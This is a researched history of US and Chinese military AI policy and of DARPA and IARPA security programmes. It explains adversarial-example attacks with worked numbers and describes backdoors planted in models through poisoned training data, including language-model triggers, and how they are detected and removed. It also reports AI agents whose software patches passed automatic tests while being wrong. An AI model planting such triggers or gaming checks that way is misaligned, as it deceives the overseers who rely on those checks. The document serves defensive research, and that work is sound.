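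The military paragraph is based on an older policy, military-civil fusion, which is meant to remove barriers between the civilian economy and the defence sector so that technology, staff and laboratories can serve both. Weinstein (2021) told a US congressional commission that a completed version would connect the armed forces, universities, state-owned defence firms, commercial firms and government agencies in one system, but was not certain that China would complete it. Xi Jinping raised the policy's status but did not invent it, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank.

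In April 2018, China's Ministry of Education issued its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018), most of which covers ordinary academic matters. According to the British Council's *China issues detailed action plan on AI development of Chinese universities* (2018), the ministry wanted universities to become major world centres of AI innovation by 2030 and to connect basic research with applications. The plan also has a passage on military-civil fusion, which The Strategist's *China's AI talent 'arms race'* quotes. In it, the ministry told universities to build AI research bases shared by the military and civilians, run joint research projects, and direct their work towards "military superiority and information superiority", with unmanned systems and human-machine teams as the models to follow.

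A civilian Chinese laboratory that works on coordinating robots may share its results with a military one, and its published papers need not mention this. Sinopsis' *The foundation of innovation under military-civil fusion* therefore warns foreign universities about cooperation agreements. But an instruction from a ministry does not show how many universities followed it, or how well.

Experts disagree about how much military-civil fusion has achieved. Kania's *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) argued that it could matter most in new fields such as AI, where the American lead is not secure. Lee's *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (2025) credits it with speeding up the modernisation of China's armed forces. Wang's *Guns and butter* (2025), the best quantitative test, is less favourable. It traced citations in both directions between civilian patents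 and 116,097 defence-related patents from 2012 to 2022. It found that China generated a large flow of knowledge between the two sectors but did so inefficiently, and that the American defence sector was better at drawing on civilian technology. Patent citations are a noisy measure because much useful knowledge is never patented, and Wang's detailed cases are drones and missiles, not AI software.

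American officials also applied the idea of military-civil fusion too loosely. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) describes how the first Trump administration used fusion to justify a broad range of policies. Chinese firms had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But when the administration tried to ban the video app TikTok, it called the app an active participant in fusion, though it could produce little evidence of harm.

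### Project Maven

In April 2017, three months before the Chinese plan, Work ordered the Pentagon to start using deep learning. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), referred to "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but the team's first task was to help analysts in the war against Islamic State.

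One drone produced many terabytes of video a day, and a team of analysts working around the clock could study only a fraction of it. The analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said that hiring another thousand analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

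Maven had a founding staff of six, none of them an expert in AI. The team bought in the expertise and worked as follows:

1. People labelled more than 150,000 images to show what objects they contained. The team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018, because the system had to cope with different altitudes, camera angles and image quality.
2. Developers trained neural networks on these images. The department's existing computers were practically useless for this, so the team built its own clusters of graphics processors.
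3. The trained networks searched new video for 38 classes of object and alerted analysts to what they found.
4. Analysts tried unfinished versions and reported the mistakes while the labelling and training continued. Work's memo set 90-day cycles for adding the algorithms to existing military systems.

Engineers usually measure both the precision of a detector of this kind, which is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall, which is the share of real objects it finds. If a video shows ten trucks and the system marks twelve objects, eight of them trucks, its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. If developers lower the confidence a network needs before it raises an alert, it will find more trucks but also raise more false alarms, which analysts have to spend time rejecting.

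Analysts were meant to check and interpret the machine's output. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the Project Maven team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said in the Department of Defense article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

Analysts began using Maven's first algorithms on real missions in early December 2017, a little over six months after the project's funding began. The project had cost about $70 million. Allen called this an incredible success, and it was very fast by the standards of military purchasing. But his evidence is the speed and the praise of users. He gives no precision or recall figures and no comparison with analysts working alone, so the case for Maven in 2017 was weaker than the case for CADET, the planning tool that nine officers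 had graded blind more than a decade earlier.

The armed forces have since gone beyond the project's original limits, using Maven's technology to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, combines video with radar, phone locations and social media. The department plans to raise spending on it to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the amount it budgeted in 2024. People still approve the strikes, but Toh and Ayoub warn that these people may defer too readily to the software's recommendations.

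### Google's staff and the Pentagon's dependence on firms

Cukor had told an industry audience that the only way to deliver AI was "with commercial partners alongside us". In October 2017 more than 300 people from companies and universities came to a Maven event, according to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. Google was one of the partners. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* reports that details of Google's role circulated among its employees and then became public within a year of the memo.

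In the spring of 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The protest resembled the campus disputes of 1969, but a company that withdrew, unlike a university that gave up a military grant, could deprive the Pentagon of technology it could not build itself.

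After the protest, General Joseph Dunford, the country's most senior officer, told senators in 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly helped the Chinese military, which turned a dispute about ethics into one about loyalty. Shanahan was more conciliatory, and said later that year that he was glad the trouble had come early and not on the eve of a conflict. The department spread its work among more firms, including the data company Palantir, and in February 2020 adopted five principles for the ethical use of AI. It did not try to replace the technology firms, and in 2019, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Defense Secretary Mark Esper was still appealing to them to work with the military.

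Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and by July it was again a partner, one of four companies that the Pentagon chose to build prototype AI agents. But the Pentagon still depended on private companies, which could object to how it used their technology. Anthropic, another of the four, sought to bar the military from using its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. In 2018 Google employees had raised the objection, but this time the company itself wanted the limits. The dispute was in the courts in the autumn of 2026.

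### The 2018 strategy, AI Next and the National Security Commission

The Defense Department completed its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. The strategy warned that China and Russia were investing in military AI and could erode American advantages. Its main remedy was to use AI sooner and more widely. A new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would spread successful projects such as Maven across the department and supply shared data and tools. The department also promised to work with companies, universities and allies, and to lead in military ethics and AI safety.

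DARPA focused more on research. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a commitment of more than $2 billion over several years to new and existing programmes. DARPA officials described the expert systems of the 1980s as the first wave of AI and statistical learning, including deep learning, as the second. DARPA wanted to bring about a third wave of machines that could understand context and adapt to it. AI Next included programmes to make AI explainable and resistant to attack.

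In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to get advice from outside the department as well. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it with Work as his deputy, so its leaders came from both sides of the Maven partnership.

In its final report, published in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners thought China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They also listed threats that had little to do with which country led in AI, such as disinformation, automated hacking, the theft of personal data and attacks on AI systems. They wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025.

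The commission asked for $2 billion in 2022 for AI research outside the Defense Department, doubling every year to reach $32 billion in 2026. It wanted the Defense Department to increase its own AI research spending from about $1.5 billion to at least $8 billion a year by 2025. It also proposed a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, to turn research into useful technology.

Congress acted on some of the commission's proposals. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion in incentives for factories and $11 billion for research and development. By then, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had created a technology directorate that did some of the work the commission wanted a new agency to do. For science more broadly, Congress mostly set spending goals (authorisations) without providing the money (appropriations).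 The 2022 law authorised about $15.6 billion for the NSF in 2024, but the agency received about $9 billion.

Federal spending on civilian AI research stayed at a few billion dollars a year. In May 2024 four senators were still calling for $32 billion. The commission's national security argument worked best for chip factories, where there was also a recent shortage and an industry asking for help.

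### What the budget categories hide

Unclassified Defense Department spending on AI rose from about $600 million in 2016 to $927 million in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The request for 2021 fell to about $800 million, even though official documents at the time called AI a priority. The department may have given AI less priority or changed what it counted as AI spending.

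A study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how much depends on the counting. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, searched the 2020 budget documents of the armed services and DARPA for words such as "neural network" and "image processing". The documents divide research into large programme elements, which contain projects, which contain components. The researchers calculated the cost of AI science and technology in three ways:

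- The component count adds up the components whose descriptions contain an AI keyword.
- The programme-element count adds up whole programme elements whose descriptions contain one.
- The maximum takes the matching programme elements and adds any matching projects and components found elsewhere.

The results for 2018 to 2020, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Way of counting | Basic research | Applied research | Advanced research | Total |
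|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component count | 1,727 | 2,878 | 1,281 | 5,886 |
| Programme-element count | 3,157 | 2,547 | 201 | 5,905 |
| Maximum | 3,880 | 5,587 | 2,098 | 11,565 |

The first two totals are almost equal, but basic research makes up 29% of the component count and 53% of the programme-element count. The larger share comes mostly from including work that isn't about AI. The Air Force's University Research Initiatives, planned to cost $1.15 billion from 2018 to 2024, counts as AI because its general description mentions AI, though none of its six components does. DARPA's main basic research line has 50 components, 19 of which concern AI.

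DARPA's AI components alone came to about $1.6 billion over the three years. AI Next's budget of more than $2 billion covered a longer period and was partly for existing programmes, so AI Next may have given a new name to much work already under way.

More than two-thirds of the AI money, including all of the Air Force's, went to work that the researchers also classified as autonomy. Military autonomy research mostly concerns drones and other vehicles without crews. Konaev and colleagues worried that this left too little for AI in cyber defence and for basic research. They also found that only 11 of the 287 AI components mentioned trust, although the department wanted soldiers to work alongside these machines. Most programme descriptions did not mention safety or security either, though DARPA had several programmes on both. The keyword method can overcount, because a manager may add "AI"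 to a description to attract money, and undercount, because short public descriptions leave things out. It also excludes the later stages of development, which include much of the effort to put systems like Maven into service.

The number of publications is another measure, but it can mislead, as it does for Russia. The Russian state increased university funding and reformed universities to make the country a leader in AI. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of English-language AI publications by Russian scientists rose six-fold, or about 25% a year, according to CSET. But Russia started from a small base, and its government was pressing universities to climb international rankings, which reward papers in English. Part of the increase could come from scientists publishing in English what they would once have published in Russian. CSET calls the count an imperfect measure of innovation. It would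 also be a poor measure of progress toward the goals that China's plan set for industry and military use.

### Whether the race was real

Doubts about the contest with China began soon after the contest did. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, reported the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that people exaggerated China's strength. In the same year, the AI Now Institute's *US China AI Race* noted the spread of the phrase "AI arms race".

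Some critics focus on who gains from the story of rivalry with China. Transformer traces the story partly to Mark Zuckerberg, who told the Senate in 2018, while answering for Facebook's handling of personal data, that restricting American technology could leave it behind Chinese competitors. Defence companies then used the same alarm to argue for more military AI. William Hartung, a longtime critic of the arms industry, argues more broadly that contractors and their investors profit from inflated accounts of foreign threats. These interests are a fair reason for suspicion, and Schmidt's position as head of the national commission gives the criticism some force. But companies can also profit from accurate warnings, so the criticism doesn't settle how strong China is.

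Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, took on the question of strength directly. They wanted to show that fear of China was a poor reason to leave American AI unregulated. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. They gave several reasons to expect the gap to last:

- Chinese laboratories depended on adapting research published abroad.
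- Of the Chinese models whose chips they could identify, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and three used Chinese ones.
- Censorship made it risky to release a chatbot that might say anything. One Chinese chief executive joked that the models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.
- New rules made companies answer for false or unwelcome output.

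WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but the comparison could mislead because WuDao 2.0 combined several models, which inflated its count.

The prediction about the gap proved inaccurate, as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was only months behind its American rivals. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* notes that a Stanford scholar had expected censorship to keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT, and that DeepSeek succeeded despite an American ban on exporting advanced chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes R1 as near the frontier and argues that China's freely available models speed up the use of AI in its factories and logistics. American Affairs argues that commentators overstated DeepSeek's technical advances,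 but that the shock proved Americans had become complacent.

The other half of Toner, Xiao and Ding's 2023 argument, that China did not appear poised to surge ahead, has held up better. Chan, testifying to Congress in April 2026, put China's best models several months or more behind the American ones. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company Zhipu rivalled leading American systems at finding security bugs but still trailed in broader abilities such as working autonomously, according to UnHerd (2026). China has shown that it can follow closely, even with fewer advanced chips, and a state that wants military AI may not need more than that. This supports Allen's point in 2017 that a technical lead in AI will be short. It gives less support to the commission's fear that China would take the lead, although the decade the commission had in mind runs to 2031.

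The United States and China also do not appear to be racing toward the same goal. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes how the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 treated AI as a contest with one finish line. Chan thinks China's policymakers want to use AI across manufacturing, health care and government, much as the 2017 plan proposed, rather than build artificial general intelligence. China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence.

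The defence analyst Paul Scharre made a similar point to Rodriguez's about the American side. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition" and noted that AI takes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget, far too little for an arms race. The 1% figure is uncertain, for the reasons the CSET study gives. The department's 2026 request for autonomy alone was $13.4 billion out of about $1 trillion, but that sum pays for whole drones as well as their software. Even so, if Scharre and Chan are right, the advantage will go to whichever armed forces first learn to use AI well, which depends more on testing, training and reliable systems than on owning the most advanced model.

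## 2016 to 2025: programmes to explain machine learning and defend against its misuse

While Project Maven was putting neural networks into service, DARPA and IARPA were funding research into when people could rely on them. The builders of a neural network usually can't say why it gave a particular answer, and a small, deliberate change to its input can make the answer wrong. Gunning (2017), in slides about DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* programme, described machine-learning models as opaque and hard for people to understand, and expected this to limit their usefulness. *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave a similar reason for DARPA's work on attacks, saying that the armed forces could not trust AI they bought or built unless someone could defend it.

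Officials funded work on understanding and defending AI systems largely because they expected soldiers and analysts to reject or misuse systems they could not check. They funded the programmes on manipulated media and software flaws for a different reason, because deepfakes and insecure civilian software threaten a country whether or not its own forces use AI.

### Explainable AI

DARPA drew up its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the aim was to create AI systems that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. A good explanation has to lower a user's trust in a wrong answer as well as raise it in a right one. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, an analyst who accepts every answer will be right 80 times, while one who spots and corrects half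 of the errors will be right 90 times. Gunning's slides listed the questions that users needed to answer, such as when the system fails and how to correct an error.

DARPA proposed three strategies, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network, or adds to it, so that it learns features people can recognise or gives a reason along with its answer.
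- **Interpretable models** have a structure that a person can follow, such as a chain of causes and effects.
- **Model induction** treats the network as a black box. Researchers vary the input, watch the output and build a simpler account of what the network does. If a network is 90% sure that a photograph shows a truck, and covering the wheels cuts this to 20%, the wheels probably mattered.

The teams tested their systems on classification, as when software picks out items of interest for an intelligence analyst, and on reinforcement learning, in which an autonomous system learns by trial and error to carry out simulated missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* links both kinds of problem to military needs. Other researchers studied the psychology of explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the programme, has a chapter on how to test explanations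 on people and a bibliography of about 60 pages.

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, 1,900 of them under supervision, according to July 2021 DARPA slides hosted by the National Academies. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, though people can like an explanation without making better decisions because of it. The University of California, Berkeley had a stronger result when it let users give a self-driving system advice as written rules. This made the car safer and increased users' trust by more than explanations alone did.

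The programme's organisers reviewed its successes and failures in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). They concluded that explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of reading them could cancel out the benefit.

Some of the teams' own findings were less encouraging. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, reported that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and could not be explained well. People also formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI worked and were slow to give them up. Another team compared four combinations of two kinds of explanation and found none clearly the best.

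Some later experiments have found that explanations improve decisions, while others have found little effect or a negative one. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed the literature and found that explanation methods are often not tested on people. XAI's user studies were therefore unusual, and they are probably its most useful contribution, even though they did not show that explanations reliably help.

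### Adversarial examples and GARD

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible within a limit, commonly that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε.

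Suppose a very simple model classifies grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it classifies the image as a stop sign, and otherwise as a speed limit sign. A photograph of a stop sign has a total of 150. An attacker who may change each pixel's brightness by 2 darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by only 0.02, but there are 10,000 pixels, so the total falls by 200 to −50 and the model classifies the image as a speed limit sign. A person would not notice the difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 2.

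A deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum when its input changes only slightly. The gradient, which developers already calculate in training, shows how much a small change to each pixel would affect the result. An attacker can calculate the gradient, change the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, and repeat. In a well-known example from 2014, researchers at Google made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda. The network had classified the original as a panda with 58% confidence, and it classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

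Many published defences failed because they hid the gradient without making the model more robust. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before the model processes the image. Most tiny changes to a pixel now have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the standard attack has no gradient to follow. But a tester can calculate the gradient as though the rounding were not there, then make the same changes. About a fifth of the pixels will cross a rounding boundary, and each will change by 10 instead of 2. The total still falls by about 200, so the rounding gives no protection. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hidden gradients, of which they broke six completely and one partly.

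DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in February 2019. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign that researchers had altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The agency said existing defences worked only against the specific attacks their designers had in mind. It wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences that would work against broad classes of attack.

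DARPA also wanted GARD to produce better tests. According to the programme's page, researchers often measured robustness in simple ways that might have little to do with security. One example is the limit on how much each pixel can change. A real attacker can print a bright patch and stick it on an object, which changes a few pixels by more than the limit allows but may still fool the model.

Companies and universities did the work together. Intel, for example, led a four-year team with the Georgia Institute of Technology. GARD researchers released four sets of public tools and data:

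- Armory, a testbed in which researchers can try their defences against known attacks and change the scenario.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences.
- APRICOT, a dataset of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings.
- A set of "test dummies" from Google Research, each of which uses a common idea for a defence, so that researchers can practise evaluating it.

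Bruce Draper, GARD's programme manager, told DARPA (2021) that trust in a system often comes from knowing that a skilled evaluator has tested it with the right tools and data. Testing systems well was a more modest goal than building a general defence, and GARD came closer to meeting it. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA planned to wind the programme down in fiscal year 2024. Turek's praise is hard to check, but other researchers can use and judge the testing tools themselves.

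### Planted backdoors and TrojAI

In an adversarial attack, the attacker usually leaves the model unchanged and alters its input. To plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, the attacker interferes during the model's development. They might add a small yellow square to some photographs of stop signs, label them "speed limit" and slip them into the training data. The model learns to recognise ordinary signs correctly, but to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. It passes normal tests because they don't include the square. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, note that attackers have succeeded by poisoning as little as 0.005% of the training data.

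IARPA began the programme in 2019 because organisations often buy models or download them from public sites, and cannot inspect the training data. It wanted to know whether a buyer with only the finished model can tell that someone has tampered with it. Research started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA added a second phase that included removing backdoors.

The test had much in common with the shared tests that DARPA had used for speech recognition in the 1980s, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) again kept the hidden data:

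1. The evaluators trained a collection of models for each round and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models, with the answers, so that teams could develop detectors.
3. Each team sent NIST its detector as a sealed software package.
4. NIST ran the package on hidden models, on a machine with no connection to the internet.
5. For each model, the detector gave a probability that someone had tampered with it, and NIST posted the team's score on a public leaderboard.

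The evaluators built 19,264 models for these rounds, from tiny networks to language models with up to nine billion parameters. They took care that a detector could not succeed by spotting something obvious. In some models the trigger worked only on one kind of road sign, only in one corner of the sign or only in one colour. In others it was a tint over the whole picture, which defeated methods that looked for a small patch. One object-detection model overlooked a zebra with a patch on it but still found the other zebras.

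The teams used two main approaches. In weight analysis, they looked for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models. In trigger inversion, they searched for a small change to the input that would reliably force the model to give a particular answer, since such a change might be the attacker's trigger. Trigger inversion took much more computing but was probably more successful, especially on larger models.

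NIST first scored the detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 50% chance of having been tampered with gets a penalty of 0.69. At 90% the penalty is 2.3, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. Teams responded by keeping their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores but did not help them find more backdoors. The programme later switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

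The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in eight of the rounds.

| Models to check | Round | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of opinion in text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question-answering models | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
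| Agents in a simple game | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores are good, but they overstate how well the methods would work for a real buyer. The perfect result on language models comes from only 12 models, and their backdoors were easy to find. The triggers were fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", repeated so often in training that a tampered model given the word "mercury" would almost always complete the phrase. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. An attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger, and there are far too many possible texts to search.

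Methods that worked on images also often failed on text until a team adapted them. False alarms were another major problem. Some clean models made mistakes that looked like backdoors, and others had picked up accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts in much the same way as a planted trigger, so a detector that flags one has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it.

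Removing a backdoor proved harder than detecting one. The programme scored removal by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the backdoor's effect that a team eliminated by the share of the model's normal ability that survived. For example, if removal cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. SRI International scored more than 0.9 on image classifiers. The best entry for language models in late 2024 scored 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the example program that NIST had given teams as a template. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that a model is clean.

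TrojAI also tested whether research on understanding AI could help with defence. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tried sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret. They compared a clean language model with one that had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". If the method had isolated the backdoor, "playfully" would have activated different features in the two models, while a harmless word such as "talkative" would not. The researchers found features for ideas such as quantity and music, but no evidence of one for the backdoor. They compared only two small models, and they suggest that the method might work better if it were trained using some knowledge of the backdoor.

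The teams included researchers from Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and several other universities, and they published many papers. IARPA released the models as public datasets, and researchers around the world have used them, though Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside participation. The collection of models, each known to be clean or to contain a backdoor, may matter more for later work on backdoors than any of the detectors.

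### Manipulated media

DARPA began its Media Forensics programme (MediFor) in 2016, before the word "deepfake" was in use. Cheap software now let almost anyone alter photographs convincingly, and analysts could not examine by hand all the suspicious pictures circulating online. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), MediFor aimed to develop numerical measures of integrity that software could apply to images and video at scale.

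MediFor researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, which *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) also uses to organise the subject:

- Digital integrity concerns the file itself. If one part of a picture has a different noise pattern or compression history from the rest, someone may have pasted it in.
- Physical integrity concerns the scene. Shadows that point in different directions suggest that the picture combines two photographs.
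- Semantic integrity concerns the context. A photograph that a caption dates to last week cannot be genuine evidence if the same picture was online five years ago.

Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which followed MediFor, concentrated on the third kind. Its researchers also had to work out where a piece of media came from and why someone had made it, since an edited holiday picture and a forged order to troops need different responses. One task was to spot genuine photographs with false captions. *Twitter-COMMs* (2021) describes a detector for this, which the researchers tested on posts about COVID-19, climate change and military vehicles. The researchers had 26,552 samples that software generated by matching pictures with captions, but only 236 Twitter samples that people made for SemaFor. The human-made samples imitate real deception better, but there are too few of them to measure accuracy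 precisely.

Detectors generally did worse on fakes from tools not covered in their training. *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) describes methods that look for the traces of particular kinds of editing, such as compression marks, noise and unnatural edges. These methods can fail on a new tool because it may leave different traces, or none that the detector has learned. For example, in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, which was separate from the DARPA programmes, the best score on the public test videos was about 83%, but the winning entry scored only about 65% on a hidden set that included material from the internet.

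SemaFor tried to shorten the delay between a new generator and a detector for it. NVIDIA let the programme's researchers test their detectors on images from its StyleGAN3 generator before releasing the software in 2021. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, which a hostile state or a criminal would not offer.

Detecting fake pictures at scale is hard even with a good detector. Suppose that one picture in a thousand is fake and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine pictures. Out of a million pictures, it will catch 950 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag 49,950 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts will be correct. Such a detector can help an analyst who already has a reason to suspect a picture, but it cannot safely remove pictures on its own.

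MediFor's main legacy was public datasets and challenges that let researchers compare their methods. In March 2024 DARPA published a catalogue of SemaFor's open-source tools and announced a public contest to detect AI-generated images.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, produced the clearest results of any of these programmes. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the government's agency for high-risk health research, and with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A similar DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ran from 2014 to 2016 and used simplified programs in a controlled testbed. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, contrasts this with the new contest, in which teams had to secure real open-source software that hospitals, energy companies and others rely on.

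The 42 entrants had fallen to seven by the final, in which each team's system had to work for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. Some of the researchers belonged to competing teams, including the winner, though all seven teams could comment on drafts. For each software project, a system had to do the following:

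1. Search the whole program, or only a recent change to it, for flaws.
2. Prove each flaw by producing an input that triggers it, for example by crashing the program.
3. Write a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
4. Judge whether warnings from other security tools were genuine.
5. Group the findings that concerned the same flaw.

A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two, because a patch saves a developer more work. Later submissions earned fewer points. A team lost 6% of its score on a project if half of its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. These figures fit a score multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were right. Teams could therefore experiment a little, but they lost more of their score if they sent developers many bad reports.

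The organisers planted flaws in the projects so that they would know what there was to find. DARPA announced that the systems had together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). In the semifinal the year before, they had found 37%. Zhang and colleagues count only 63 planted flaws in the scored projects, which would make the shares higher. The systems also found previously unreported flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

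DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152, far less than a security specialist would charge for the same work. This figure excludes the two years teams spent building their systems. Each finalist also had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, though none spent it all.

Team Atlanta, a large group that included Georgia Tech researchers, won the final with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. The gap was mostly due to reliability, as several teams' systems stopped working or slowed badly. For two of them, the likely cause was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug, which finished sixth, found more flaws than most of its rivals but lost most of its patch points because of an error in how its system submitted patches.

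Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the result was due to new techniques. They tried fuzzing, an established method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Two simple AI agents each patched about half of the flaws. A system that applied these basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models contributed most where an attacker's input had to follow a complicated format, or where the system could study a recent change to the code.

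The experiment also showed that automatic tests can miss bad patches. Experts found that between 38% and 46% of the simple agents' patches were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test. Some limited how many times a faulty loop could run but did not correct the loop. Others stopped the crash but changed what the program did. About 16% to 21% of the two most successful teams' patches were wrong, so a maintainer would still need to read each one.

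DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, which makes this the most complete public output of the five efforts. The systems were built for large cloud clusters, so a volunteer with one computer would struggle to use them. DARPA and ARPA-H offered further prizes for bringing the tools into real critical software. Newer AI models may do more than the open-source release or the prizes to make such tools practical. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was strikingly good at finding and repairing flaws in early 2026, and they expect stronger models to allow simpler systems.

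### What DARPA started next

DARPA's later programmes take up problems that the earlier ones left open. Artificial Intelligence Quantified aims to guarantee a model's behaviour in advance, whereas XAI mostly tried to explain decisions afterwards. GARD's testbed results had not settled how great the risks are in the field, and SABER, the battlefield red team, continues GARD's work there.

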